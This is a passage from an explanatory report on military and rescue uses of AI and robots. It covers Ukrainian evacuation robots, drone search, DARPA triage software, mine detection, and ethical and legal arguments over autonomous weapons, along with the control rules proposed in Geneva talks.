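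Filler worries most about software that predicts an enemy attack. Leaders who strike first on such a prediction may feel that the technology compelled them, which makes the algorithm a "synthetic scapegoat". He imagines a leader thinking, "I did not choose to kill; the system certified the risk as acceptable." Filler attributes any accountability gap to the choices institutions make. He argues that software can help close it, because its logs may record what a commander saw and which options he or she rejected. But if the army keeps the logs secret, they can't be used to hold anyone accountable. Filler also warns against using responsibility as a reason to avoid AI altogether, since a commander who refuses a more precise system must answer for the civilians it would have spared.

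Calling a weapon "just a tool" can also hide a lack of human judgement in its use. Renic and Schwarz cite the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, who argues that people who design a machine to make all the critical decisions without human control have in fact delegated the legal and ethical judgements to it. In the ambulance case, it is true that the commander used a munition against military trucks, but that description leaves out that nobody looked at the vehicle before the munition hit it.

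## AI and robots in rescue, evacuation and mine clearance

A machine can remove a person from danger, from a decision, or from both. The munition that hit the ambulance did both, since its commander was far from the road and did not choose the vehicle. A medic in a bunker who steers a robot to a wounded soldier is out of danger but still decides which way to go, whom to fetch and when to turn back. Software that ranks casualties takes over part of a medic's decision, but the medic still has to run in among them and is as exposed as before.

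Machines save lives in rescue work, and people who favour military AI often cite this. If most of the benefit comes from remote control, however, it is weak evidence for handing decisions to software. Remote control is much older than AI. LB.ua's *Роботизація кілзони* (2026) traces today's ground robots to the Goliath, a German tracked vehicle of the Second World War that carried about 60 kilograms of explosives and was connected to its operator by a 650-metre cable.

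### Evacuating the wounded in Ukraine

Drones now watch and attack almost anything that moves within about 20 kilometres of the front in Ukraine. Under Western military doctrine, a badly wounded soldier should reach medical care within an hour. Ukrainian soldiers may wait several days, according to *Evacuation of wounded using ground-based robotic complex*, which retells a New York Times report. An anaesthesiologist told the newspaper that evacuation teams are "big priority targets for Russia".

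Ukraine has responded by sending ground robots, small wheeled or tracked vehicles that an operator drives by radio or satellite link. Their use has grown quickly. Glavcom's *Яку частку медичних евакуацій на фронті забезпечують роботи?* gives 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, and UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* gives 31,398 in October.

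These totals mix evacuations with supply runs, and supply runs seem to make up most of them. 24 Kanal's *Скільки життів врятували наземні роботи на службі гвардійців* reports that Ukraine's National Guard used its robots to move 1,477 tonnes of cargo and 113 wounded soldiers in roughly the first half of the year. Colonel Ihor Plis of the Medical Forces Command told Glavcom that robots carry out only 0.25 to 0.3% of all medical evacuations. Soldiers still leave the front mostly on foot or in armoured vehicles, cars and quad bikes.

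Nobody has published a success rate or a loss rate for the whole army. London Loves Business' *The machines taking the bullets* notes that Artan, a special operations unit, reported rescuing 45 troops over the summer but not how many robots it used or how many trips they made. Plis described a mission in which a unit lost five robots in a row. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) describes a rescue that succeeded after ten failures and the loss of two robots. A medical battalion ran six robotic evacuations in a single day in April, according to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026). Units publicise their most remarkable missions, so these cases can't be used to estimate an average. Defense News also relays the General Staff's claim that robots have cut casualties by up to 30%, but does not explain the calculation.

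### Thirty-three days

The best-documented rescue ended in early November 2025. A severely injured soldier with a tourniquet had been trapped for 33 days in a settlement that Russian forces controlled. Euromaidan Press' *Trapped for 33 days in occupied zone, wounded Ukrainian soldier rescued* recounts that six attempts to reach him by robot had failed because the enemy or the terrain destroyed or disabled all six machines, four of them borrowed from neighbouring units.

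Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory* details the seventh. On the way in, the robot set off an anti-personnel mine, which damaged a wheel. It still picked up the soldier, and although a Russian drone hit it on the way back, it reached the transfer point. The journey took 5 hours 58 minutes and covered 64 kilometres, 37 of them on the damaged wheel. Polskie Radio's *Ukrainian robot evacuates wounded soldier from Russian-held area after 33 days* (2025) describes the vehicle as remote-controlled.

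A commander could hardly have sent seven crews, one after another, on a mission with those odds. With robots, each failure meant losing a machine. This is the strongest case for removing people from danger, and the robots did not need software that makes decisions.

The patient is still in danger, however, and now has no medic. Most of these robots carry the wounded in the open, and Plis said that some patients have had to shoot at drones themselves. Armour helps protect them. Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline* reports that in another mission, a drone hit a robot carrying a wounded soldier after about four kilometres, but he escaped further injury because he was inside an armoured capsule. Soldiers from a neighbouring unit then had to retrieve him.

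A robot also can't treat anyone. If a comrade has tied a tourniquet high on the thigh and the ride lasts for hours, the soldier may lose the whole leg. Artem Yatsenko, who coordinates rotations for the Hospitallers medical battalion, told Glavcom that medics in an armoured vehicle can loosen or move the tourniquet and save the leg. Crews therefore often use a robot only for the most dangerous stretch. A driver with the 128th Brigade told Radio Svoboda (*Дрони рятують життя солдатів*) that his armoured vehicle had to turn back twice during one evacuation, the second time after losing three wheels to three mines. On the third attempt, a robot carried two wounded men about three kilometres to the vehicle.

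Recovering broken robots can put people in danger. Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots* describes soldiers going onto exposed ground near Pokrovsk to retrieve them.

### How much of this is autonomous?

The published evidence suggests that evacuation robots decide very little themselves. In October 2026 a robot carrying a wounded man got stuck in mud in an open field in the Kharkiv region, and the unit sent a second robot to pull it out. UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier* credits the rescue, which took more than six hours, to three human decision-makers: an operator, a navigator and a squad leader.

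The main exception is a run by the National Guard's "Lava" regiment, which says one of its robots drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator's intervention. Soldiers had laser-scanned the route beforehand to build a three-dimensional model, and the robot followed a path they had set. The regiment calls this a world first, which is hard to check. The practical gain is believable, since the operator can watch for mines and drones instead of steering, and the robot can carry on if the satellite link drops. UA.News presents evacuation as a promising use of the technology but does not say that the robot carried a patient on this run. Following a set path also leaves much less for the software to decide than choosing whom to collect would.

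### Finding survivors

A rescue can't start until someone knows where the survivor is. The New York Times report describes how a Russian drone dropped a munition on a Ukrainian soldier named Oleksandr near the village of Lyptsi. The drone's pilot took him for dead and went after his comrades, but a Ukrainian drone pilot watching through a thermal camera saw him start to move. Another pilot flew a drone with a small loudspeaker over him and told him to crawl towards the light.

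Recognition software can help when there is too much ground for people to watch. A drone flies back and forth over the search area, and a classifier marks patches of its colour or thermal images that may show a person. Trees are the hardest obstacle, because the canopy hides most of the body. *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests using airborne optical sectioning* (Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, 2021) describes a system that combines thermal images from many points along the flight. The software aligns the images at ground level, which blurs the branches but keeps a warm body on the forest floor sharp.

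In 17 field experiments, one research team's drone found 38 of 42 hidden people. On fixed flight paths it found 30 of 34. When it could take more pictures to check doubtful spots, it found all eight. With so few people, a drone that finds only 70% of people would still find all eight about one time in 17. In an earlier paper, the team reported that the software found 93% of the people in test images and that 96% of its detections were real people.

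A real search would have a lower share of correct detections because there are so few people to find, just as target lists are unreliable on a road where few people are combatants. Suppose that one person is missing in ten square kilometres and the software raises five false alarms per square kilometre. At best, one flag in 51 is right. An operator who can check each flag on a screen in a minute would take less than an hour, but a team that has to walk to each one and needs 20 minutes per flag would take about 17 hours, which may be too late for the missing person.

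Drones can save a lot of time even without recognition software. Karaca, Cicek and colleagues (2018), in *The potential use of unmanned aircraft systems (drones) in mountain search and rescue operations*, staged 20 searches for a mannequin on snow. Teams on foot reached it in a median of 57.3 minutes, compared with 8.9 minutes for teams with a drone and a snowmobile. The snowmobile accounts for some of that difference, so a fairer measure of the drone is the area searched per minute, which rose about 22-fold.

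Recognition software does worst with people who look unlike its training images, and in a rescue these are often the people who most need to be found. Joshua Gaus, an engineer at the University of Maryland, points out that casualties may be half-buried in rubble, hidden by leaves or missing a limb, and that a robot will miss what it has not been trained to recognize.

### Software that ranks the injured

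*Triage* is the quick sorting of casualties by who needs care first. It matters most when there are too few medics. *Transforming Combat Casualty Care*, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, says that present methods cannot reliably predict who needs life-saving care first. DARPA ran a three-year competition, the DARPA Triage Challenge, to improve these methods.

*When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal by one of the teams, RoboScout of the University of Maryland. The team staged a 13-vehicle crash with two dozen casualties, played by volunteers and two talking manikins. For ten minutes, two drones and three four-legged robots searched the wreckage, photographed people, spoke to them and estimated their injuries. Coloured pins appeared on the medics' tablets, red for urgent, yellow for less urgent and black for dead. The medics looked at the pins,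 split the patients between them and ran in. One medic later said that a casualty with a groin wound, played by a manikin, would have died without quick treatment.

RoboScout won the $1.5 million top prize in November 2026, according to *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026). The year before, it came second with 630 points, behind the 728 scored by DART, a team led by the research organisation Battelle. In that round, DARPA deducted points for wrong submissions, so a team could not win by reporting every possible injury. DART scored 536 in one run and 192 in the other, which suggests that performance can vary widely between scenarios.

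In one part of the final, DARPA scored the machines separately on finding casualties, making a first assessment, examining injuries in detail and measuring vital signs. In the other, robots and medics worked together. UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, says RoboScout and its medics found every casualty the organisers had placed, while medics without robots found about half. The team also spotted three people who seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding.

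The result is impressive, but it has two major limitations. People controlled RoboScout's machines by hand for almost 40% of each run, although the machines can operate autonomously, so the success was partly the operators' work. The casualties were also actors and manikins, whereas real patients have old injuries and illnesses that are not scripted. Jeremy Pamplin, who runs the programme for DARPA, said that the teams trained their models mostly on simulations, so they still have to check them on data from real trauma patients.

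The US Army has tried sensors that a medic attaches to a casualty to detect problems such as internal bleeding. Hepburn's *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine* describes a test of six companies' devices with combat medics in Poland in May 2026, but gives no accuracy figures.

In the crash rehearsal, the medics chose their patients from a map that software had drawn. A wrong black pin on that map is more dangerous than a wrong yellow one, which a medic can correct on arrival, because medics are not meant to go to casualties marked black. With two medics and two dozen casualties, they might not look at that person again until it is too late. Automation bias would make this worse.

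### Mines and bombs

Bomb disposal is the clearest case of using robots only to keep people out of danger. The US-made TALON robot has carried cameras and an arm towards suspect devices since 2000, and according to LB.ua, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan greatly boosted such machines. The technician watches from a distance, so the army loses only the robot if it sets off the bomb. The technician still decides what to cut, move or blow up.

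Software can help more in mine clearance, which involves far more searching. A drone photographs a field in overlapping strips, a program stitches the pictures into a map, and a classifier marks objects that look like mines. Clearance teams can then decide where to start and where to set the boundary of the danger area without first walking through it.

Baur, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Applying deep learning to automate UAV-based detection of scatterable landmines*, tested software that looks for the PFM-1, a small plastic mine scattered by aircraft and rockets, in drone images. Accuracy was 99.3% when some of the test images came from the same surroundings as the training images, but fell to 71.5% in surroundings entirely new to the software. Newer software may well do better, but the lower figure is nearly always the relevant one for a clearance team, since the software hasn't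 been trained on the field they are clearing.

Even the higher figure would not be good enough on its own. If software finds each mine with a probability of 99%, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 100 mines is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Under international mine action standards, land counts as cleared only when the team has removed or destroyed all the explosive hazards in it down to an agreed depth. A camera records only the surface. It may miss a mine under grass, and a buried mine leaves at most indirect traces, such as disturbed soil. An area left unmarked on the map may therefore still contain mines, so people with detectors, dogs or machines still have to check it.

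Someone also has to confirm the marks, because most suspicious objects are harmless. RAND's *Alternatives for Landmine Detection* (2003) reports that clearance teams in Cambodia dug up about 200 million items between 1992 and 1998, of which fewer than 0.3% were mines or other explosives. The rest was mainly scrap metal that had set off their detectors. Software that halved the false alarms without missing more mines would prevent nearly half of these excavations and let deminers reach the next village sooner, but a person would still decide whether a field is safe.

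### What each mistake costs

The same classifier should work with a very different threshold in a search than in an attack. Let *p* be the chance that a marked object is what the user is looking for, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting makes sense when the expected cost of ignoring the object, *pM*, is greater than the expected cost of acting on it, (1 − *p*)*F*. Rearranged, that means acting when

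*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose that checking a false alarm takes a search team ten minutes, and that its leader would spend 1,000 minutes to avoid missing the survivor. The team should check anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a person. Now suppose that a commander considers hitting a civilian lorry 20 times as bad as letting an army truck escape. The commander should not fire below about 95%. (The law's demands do not reduce to one such number, and the formula works only if the software's scores match real frequencies.)

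| Task | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for survivors | Rescuers check an empty spot | The survivor may die |
| Marking mines | A deminer digs up scrap | Someone steps on the mine, perhaps years later |
| Triage | A medic treats someone who could have waited, while others wait longer | A dying casualty gets no help in time |
| Selecting targets for attack | Civilians die | The enemy keeps a truck |

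Search and mine clearance can tolerate many false alarms because a person checks each one before anything irreversible happens. Success in these tasks is therefore poor evidence for weapons that act on the software's output without that check.

Triage leaves less room for error because, when medics are scarce, a false alarm that sends one to the wrong patient can cause another to die. Any threshold also involves a moral choice about whether to favour the patient closest to death, the one most likely to survive or the one who can return to fighting. A developer who turns those aims into a score makes that choice in advance for every casualty. A responsibility gap can therefore open, as it can after a strike, even though everyone involved was trying to save lives.

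### What rescue swarms leave to people

A *swarm* is a group of drones that coordinate with each other, each following fairly simple rules. One operator can't steer 50 drones by hand, so designers have to choose which decisions to leave to the operator. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews those choices for STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops swarms for armed forces and first responders.

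In the systems that Longo discusses, the drones coordinate themselves, and software merges their readings into one picture. The operator supervises, interprets the picture, and intervenes or overrides when something looks wrong. Commanders and medics act on the result. The operator's judgement depends on the software's display, which may highlight warm bodies and smooth over areas where the readings are unclear. A survivor under wet rubble, who gives off little heat at the surface, may never appear on it. Longo warns that rescue could come to depend on showing up in the system, so that responders overlook needs that sensors can't easily measure.

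Some designs change the division of control between operator and drones during the mission. STEADFAST is exploring software that estimates the operator's mental workload from signals such as brain activity and heart rate, and gives the drones more autonomy when the operator seems overloaded. This could prevent mistakes, but it could also take decisions away from operators when the situation is hardest, and operators who rarely handle difficult cases lose practice at them. Longo wants operators to be able to see when and why the autonomy changes, and to override it. He also suggests a plain notice of the operator's current role, such as "you are now acting as gatekeeper".

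The EU's AI Act classes software for emergency dispatch and emergency patient triage as high-risk and requires human oversight of it, although the act does not cover exclusively military systems. Longo doubts that naming a supervisor is enough, since a rescue operator without real power or information can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they could not control, just as a weapons operator can.

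### The same robot with ammunition on board

Robots used for evacuation usually do other military work too. In April 2026, a unit near Lyman sent a robot with "Grandma, get on!" written on its blanket to fetch a 77-year-old woman from the area between the two armies. Defense News reports that the same unit uses its robots to haul ammunition and evacuate soldiers on that part of the front. A Ukrainian drone commander says the forces that operate such robots also carry out attacks and lay mines. Some ground robots carry guns. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes operators using three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns to kill a squad of five Russian soldiers.

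Using the same robot for medical and other tasks creates a legal problem. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 requires armies to respect and protect vehicles that carry the wounded. Additional Protocol I of 1977 defines a medical transport as any means of transport that a party to the conflict controls and assigns *exclusively* to medical transportation, permanently or for a limited period. The definition doesn't mention a driver, so a robot can qualify. A red cross or red crescent makes the vehicle easier to recognise, but its protection comes from its medical use.

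According to Plis, a robot often takes ammunition, water and equipment to the front and picks up a wounded soldier on the way back. It is a lawful target on the way out, but might count as a temporary medical transport on the return journey if the army has assigned it exclusively to medical work for that whole journey. A Russian pilot who watched it deliver shells an hour earlier would have little reason to think its status had changed. Medical crews may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, but a machine gun mounted on the robot would go well beyond that.

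The ban on attacking fighters who are too badly hurt to fight also protects the soldier himself, whatever he is riding on, as long as he commits no hostile act. If he fires at the drone chasing him, lawyers could disagree about whether he is still protected.

An army could reduce the confusion by reserving some robots for the wounded and marking them clearly. That would leave fewer robots to carry supplies, and wounded soldiers might wait longer if the nearest robot was a supply robot. The marking would also help only if the other side respected it, and Russian forces reportedly hunt evacuation teams. Drones that select targets by category would add a further danger, because one trained on pictures of ground robots would match the vehicle's outline whether it carried shells or a patient.

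## Whether the risk-reduction argument extends to weapons

Robots that carry the wounded or approach a bomb protect people mainly because their operators are somewhere else. Some philosophers and engineers think similar reasoning supports machines that kill. The philosopher Bradley Strawser bases his argument on a commander's duty to protect soldiers. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, bases his on what soldiers under stress do to civilians, and thinks machines could behave better.

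### A commander's duty to soldiers

Strawser's 2010 argument is about drones that a crew flies remotely. Its main premise is the *principle of unnecessary risk*. A commander who orders someone to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to lethal danger if a safer method would achieve the goal equally well, provided the safer method is just and doesn't make the world worse. If a drone can destroy a radar station as effectively as a piloted aircraft can, the commander should send the drone. Strawser sees the use of drones as one more step in "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe" (quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2014).

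Few people would reject the principle, but its conditions are hard to meet. The attack must serve a just cause, but both sides usually claim one, and no test can settle who is right. Someone must also show that the machine does the job as well as a soldier would, including sparing civilians, and that using it makes soldiers safer.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) extends the risk-reduction argument to weapons that select their own targets. According to a blog post, *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), Strawser limited his 2010 argument to weapons with a human in or on the loop and recommended that Western nations ban the development of all others.

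The risk-reduction argument only partly extends to autonomous weapons. A crew that flies a drone from another continent is already out of danger, so letting software choose the target makes none of them safer. Autonomy protects soldiers only where remote control doesn't work well, such as when the enemy jams the link, hunts the operators or attacks too fast for anyone to respond. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) adds the case of submarines, which have to stay out of radio contact to avoid detection. In such cases, the military might otherwise send people.

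### Machines without fear or anger

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expects machines to be better than soldiers, though not perfect. A robot feels no anger or fear, and because it need not protect itself, it can hold fire until it has identified the target with more certainty. It could have better sensors and combine more information in the time available. It also need not distort new information to fit existing expectations, a habit that Arkin thinks helped cause the *Vincennes* disaster. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record any crimes they commit, which might deter some of those crimes.

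His evidence about people includes a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

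The argument has four premises:

1. Soldiers break the rules of war fairly often, partly out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge.
2. A machine has no such feelings and need not defend itself.
3. It can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones at least as well as soldiers in the same place.
4. An army should use whichever of the two does less unlawful harm.

The survey supports only the premise about soldiers. The claim about telling targets apart needs field tests, and Arkin himself lists this task among the "daunting problems" engineers have yet to solve.

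The advantage of not having to defend oneself doesn't depend on autonomy either. Strawser argues that drone pilots have less reason to shoot too soon because they are in no danger.

A weapon's lack of feeling can also endanger civilians. Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, and several of them are policies, such as punishing a population or gaining a strategic advantage. Software would carry out such a policy without hesitation, but soldiers sometimes hold back. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which only 15% of 400 men had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have questioned that figure, but if soldiers are at all reluctant to kill, their reluctance protects some of the people they are told to shoot.

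### From a missile to a person in a town

Both arguments work best in missile defence. Suppose a warship in open sea detects a missile 20 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres per second. It will arrive in about 22 seconds. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, notes that any delay in firing at an approaching missile can be fatal. An automatic gun therefore protects the crew when a gun that has to wait for approval might fire too late. The software has to recognise a fast object on a collision course, and there is nobody inside the missile.

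If the ship is instead in a busy strait under an air route, the crew has just as little time, but the radar also picks up airliners and friendly jets. In such conditions in 2003, Patriot's computer misclassified a jet as a missile. The case for automatic fire is still good if the navy knows how often the software raises false alarms in that traffic, and if the crew switches to manual control when an attack is unlikely.

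If the crew has an hour to decide and the target is an enemy warship, most of the case for autonomy disappears, because a person has time to assess the situation and a remotely controlled weapon would keep the crew just as safe. The main exception is a submarine without a radio link. Its software would have to tell warships from merchant ships, and enemy warships from neutral ones. That is hard, but the sea contains fewer kinds of object than a city does. Sparrow, who wants a ban, accepts that autonomous weapons could distinguish lawful targets well enough in such restricted settings.

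A better sensor doesn't solve the problem of identifying an ammunition truck, because the truck's shape doesn't show what it carries. Soldiers in open desert have no civilians around them to be confused with, but the software also has to detect which soldiers are wounded or surrendering.

Finally, when soldiers are in a town, Sparrow points out that a weapon would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and that in some countries men carry rifles as a matter of honour. It would also have to count the unarmed people nearby, including children, before anyone could judge whether the expected harm was excessive. Pfaff describes soldiers who burst into a room and see children running at them with knives. If the soldiers know that Sikhs traditionally wear a dagger, and can see that the children are playing, they will hold their fire. He thinks programming a robot to make that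 inference would be daunting and perhaps impossible.

The survey that Arkin relies on comes from a war of this last kind, in which American troops fought insurgents who lived among civilians. Yet in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he says that machines able to follow the rules of war in such conflicts are not a short-term prospect. He wants to confine them to narrow situations in wars between states, alongside soldiers, and he supports a moratorium until they meet international standards. His best evidence of human failure therefore comes from the kind of war where he is least ready to use machines. It is less relevant to narrow roles such as operating a ship's anti-missile gun, where crews have few opportunities to take revenge on civilians.

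### Moving the risk to civilians

Soldiers who are unsure about a figure in a doorway can go closer, at some risk to themselves. If their army sends a munition instead and tolerates more mistakes, it protects the soldiers by endangering whoever is in the doorway.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons but reject that trade. They require that civilians on the other side face a lower risk of wrongful death than they would from an all-human force, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible.

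They do not think a smaller death total would be enough. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but raises the risk for one million of those people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. Those people could fairly object that the policy sacrifices them for others. However, if a weapon removed the risk to soldiers and also reduced the risk to civilians, neither group would have that complaint, even though the soldiers gained more.

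This is a good test, and better than Arkin's, which Sparrow criticises for looking only at results. An army that kills fewer civilians than average is still forbidden to attack one. But the test depends on what the army would otherwise have done. Suppose it would have sent soldiers on 100 raids, each with a 2% chance of wrongly killing someone, so that two raids would be expected to do so. Machines cut the chance to 1%, but because no soldier's life is at stake, the army launches 500 attacks. Five of these are expected to kill someone wrongly, so civilians are worse off even though each attack is safer than a raid.

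The feasibility condition also requires an army to reduce the risk as far as it can. If a radio link would let a person catch some of the software's mistakes, an army that leaves the person out has not met that condition.

### Starting wars more easily

Weapons that spare soldiers could make wars easier to start, because a government that expects few of its own soldiers to die has less to justify to voters. According to the blog post's summary, Strawser replies that any technological advantage has this effect because it improves the odds of success, so ruling out drones for this reason would also rule out most effective weapons.

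The reply shows that autonomy isn't uniquely to blame, since piloted drones spare soldiers too. But Strawser's principle favours the safer method only if using it doesn't make the world worse, as needless wars would. Some people argue instead that limited drone strikes give governments an alternative to invasion. To compare the two effects, historians would need to know which wars governments considered but decided not to fight, and records of those are patchy.

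Autonomy does create a new danger, because a weapon could start hostilities by mistake. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, asks whether a weapon that opens hostilities without human oversight could satisfy the rules on going to war. Suppose two navies are watching each other in peacetime and the software on one ship mistakes a patrol aircraft for a missile. That ship fires the first shot, though no government has decided to fight. Automatic fire is useful against real missiles because it is fast, but that speed also leaves nobody time to stop a mistaken shot.

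### Surrender and dignity

An autonomous weapon can be lawful even if its software cannot reliably recognise surrender, though some critics disagree. Artillery shells can't recognise surrender either, and armies may lawfully fire them at a position where nobody is known to have surrendered. The question doesn't arise when the target is an incoming missile. The critics' objection is much stronger against a munition that circles for an hour and then selects one man, because he may have had his hands up for several minutes, and the commander knew before launch that the software would not respond to that.

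The dignity objection would apply even if the software never made a mistake. In Sparrow's version, which draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, the rule against attacking civilians rests on a respect for persons that people also owe to their enemies. When software matches a soldier to a profile and kills him, nobody has considered him as a human being, even if he was a lawful target.

An obvious reply is that a gunner shelling a set of coordinates hasn't considered anyone either, and that people who would otherwise have died by mistake might care more about accuracy than about who or what was aiming. Sparrow concedes that the strongest form of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If a commander kills using the robot, whether this shows disrespect depends largely on what people, by convention, take that way of killing to express.

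That concession considerably weakens the critics' case, because many of them also insist that a machine can't be an agent. It is hard to hold both that the commander remains fully responsible and that the robot is the one who kills. The conventional version of the argument survives. Most people think it wrong to mutilate a dead enemy, although he can't feel it, and they may come to see killing by algorithm in a similar way. Sparrow thinks this is enough to support a demand for a ban, but it seems a rather weak basis for one if the weapon really did save civilians. By the same reasoning, it would also be wrong for an officer to approve a name after 20 seconds because its score is high, though the reasoning gives no grounds for objecting to a gun that shoots down missiles.

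### Human error and machine error

Most of these arguments compare people with machines. In 2023, for example, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that bias and emotion make people poor at targeting, and that accountability gaps for autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those that already exist for soldiers. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that armies are mostly combining people and machines. People label the training data and set the target profiles, and software then influences what an officer sees and chooses. When a strike goes wrong, it is often impossible to tell whether the error was human or mechanical.

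Pfaff gives an example from Iraq, where some units used software to recommend the safest road for convoys. Convoys had stopped using one of the most dangerous roads in the area, so after a while the software had no recent attacks on record there. It then recommended that road, and attackers killed American soldiers on it. The software worked as its designers intended, the drivers had been sensible to avoid the road, and the planners followed advice based on real data. Calling the result a "machine error" or a "human error" therefore explains very little.

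Bo mentions the idea of a *forced error*, a mistake that a person makes but that earlier parts of the system made inevitable. An officer with a wrong record and no time to check it might well commit one. Counting the officer's approval as a human error would make people look worse and the software better.

She has other doubts about accuracy figures, because states have not agreed on how often an autonomous weapon may be wrong before it counts as indiscriminate, and statistics on how often people misidentify targets are lacking.

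All this undermines claims that the software is right more often than soldiers are, but some other comparisons are still possible. For example, a hospital can compare how many patients die when surgical teams use a new device and when they don't, without deciding which deaths to blame on the device.

### What a fair comparison would measure

An army could compare whole ways of fighting in the same way, using soldiers on the spot, a remotely piloted drone, an autonomous weapon with a human supervisor and one without, on similar missions against similar targets. Investigators would count the civilians killed and injured, the attacks on people who were surrendering or wounded, the army's own losses and the enemy targets that escaped. They would also need the total number of attacks, in case safer missions led the army to attack more often. Ideally the army would assign the methods at random,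 because if commanders trust a machine only on easy missions, its results will look misleadingly good.

If one method wrongly hits civilians in 2% of attacks and another in 1%, researchers need data from about 2,300 attacks with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

No public data come close to what is needed to test the risk-reduction argument for autonomous weapons. The American campaign against Iran included enough attacks for such a test, but nobody has published an independent finding on what each one hit. Strawser quotes figures in which drones killed far fewer civilians for each fighter killed than conventional forces did. People flew those drones and chose the targets, so the figures support remote control at most. Arkin describes his ethical software as a prototype that his laboratory had tested in simulation.

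Armies could test the software's recognition fairly well in exercises, with actors playing civilians, wounded soldiers and fighters who surrender. Exercises would test Arkin's argument less well, because he is most interested in how a machine compares with soldiers who are frightened or angry, and soldiers in an exercise know that nobody is trying to kill them.

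## Rules meant to preserve human control

Nobody has published such a comparison, so governments are debating the rules without it. Most of the proposed rules limit what a commander may ask an autonomous weapon to do. Each would prevent only some failures.

### What a rule can require

A rule can restrict the *types of target*. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. These objects won't have returned to civilian use by the time the munition arrives, as a bus that carries troops for a day might. The rule would have ruled out the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target. It would also rule out a civilian lorry loaded with shells, so an army would have to attack the lorry with a weapon that a person aims.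 The rule would not stop software from mistaking an ambulance for a tank.

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of civilian vehicles that the software can misidentify, though they don't make any single identification more reliable. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the Geneva expert group, also listed a limit on the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out by itself. Such a cap helps limit repeated errors. Suppose an army launches 40 munitions whose software mistakes a common farm lorry for an army truck. All 40 could hit lorries before anyone finds out. If the army launches them five at a time and checks the results in between, it can stop after the first five, provided someone can see what they hit.

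Testing can reveal errors that nobody knew about, but it requires many trials. To be 95% confident that software wrongly attacks fewer than 1% of civilian lorries, testers have to show it about 300 of them without it attacking any, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Testing it separately in snow, rain, dust and darkness would take about 1,200. The results may no longer apply if the enemy then repaints its lorries.

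Training helps operators who, like the Patriot crews, don't know how the software fails. It can't help an officer who has 20 seconds for each target, or one whose superior overrules every refusal.

Under the December draft, a *way to stop the weapon* could be either people deactivating it in time or the weapon destroying or disabling itself. A stop command needs a radio link, which jamming may cut. A timer works without a link and would limit the open-ended searches that Russian drones reportedly make over Kyiv, but it can't react to an ambulance that turns onto the road. A drone that blows itself up over a city may still kill someone, so a device that disarms the warhead would be safer.

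Finally, a rule can *ban weapons that target people*. The ICRC's proposed wording would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Software would then never have to judge whether someone is surrendering, wounded or a civilian. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire them. The ban would not protect people inside vehicles, such as a family whose car the software mistakes for a military vehicle.

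None of these limits applies when people aim a weapon at a target that software recommended. American planners sent missiles to fixed coordinates in Minab, so even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered that strike.

### The control provisions in the Geneva text

The expert group adopted its final text by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September 2026. The Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the talks actually ended early on Saturday. The text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

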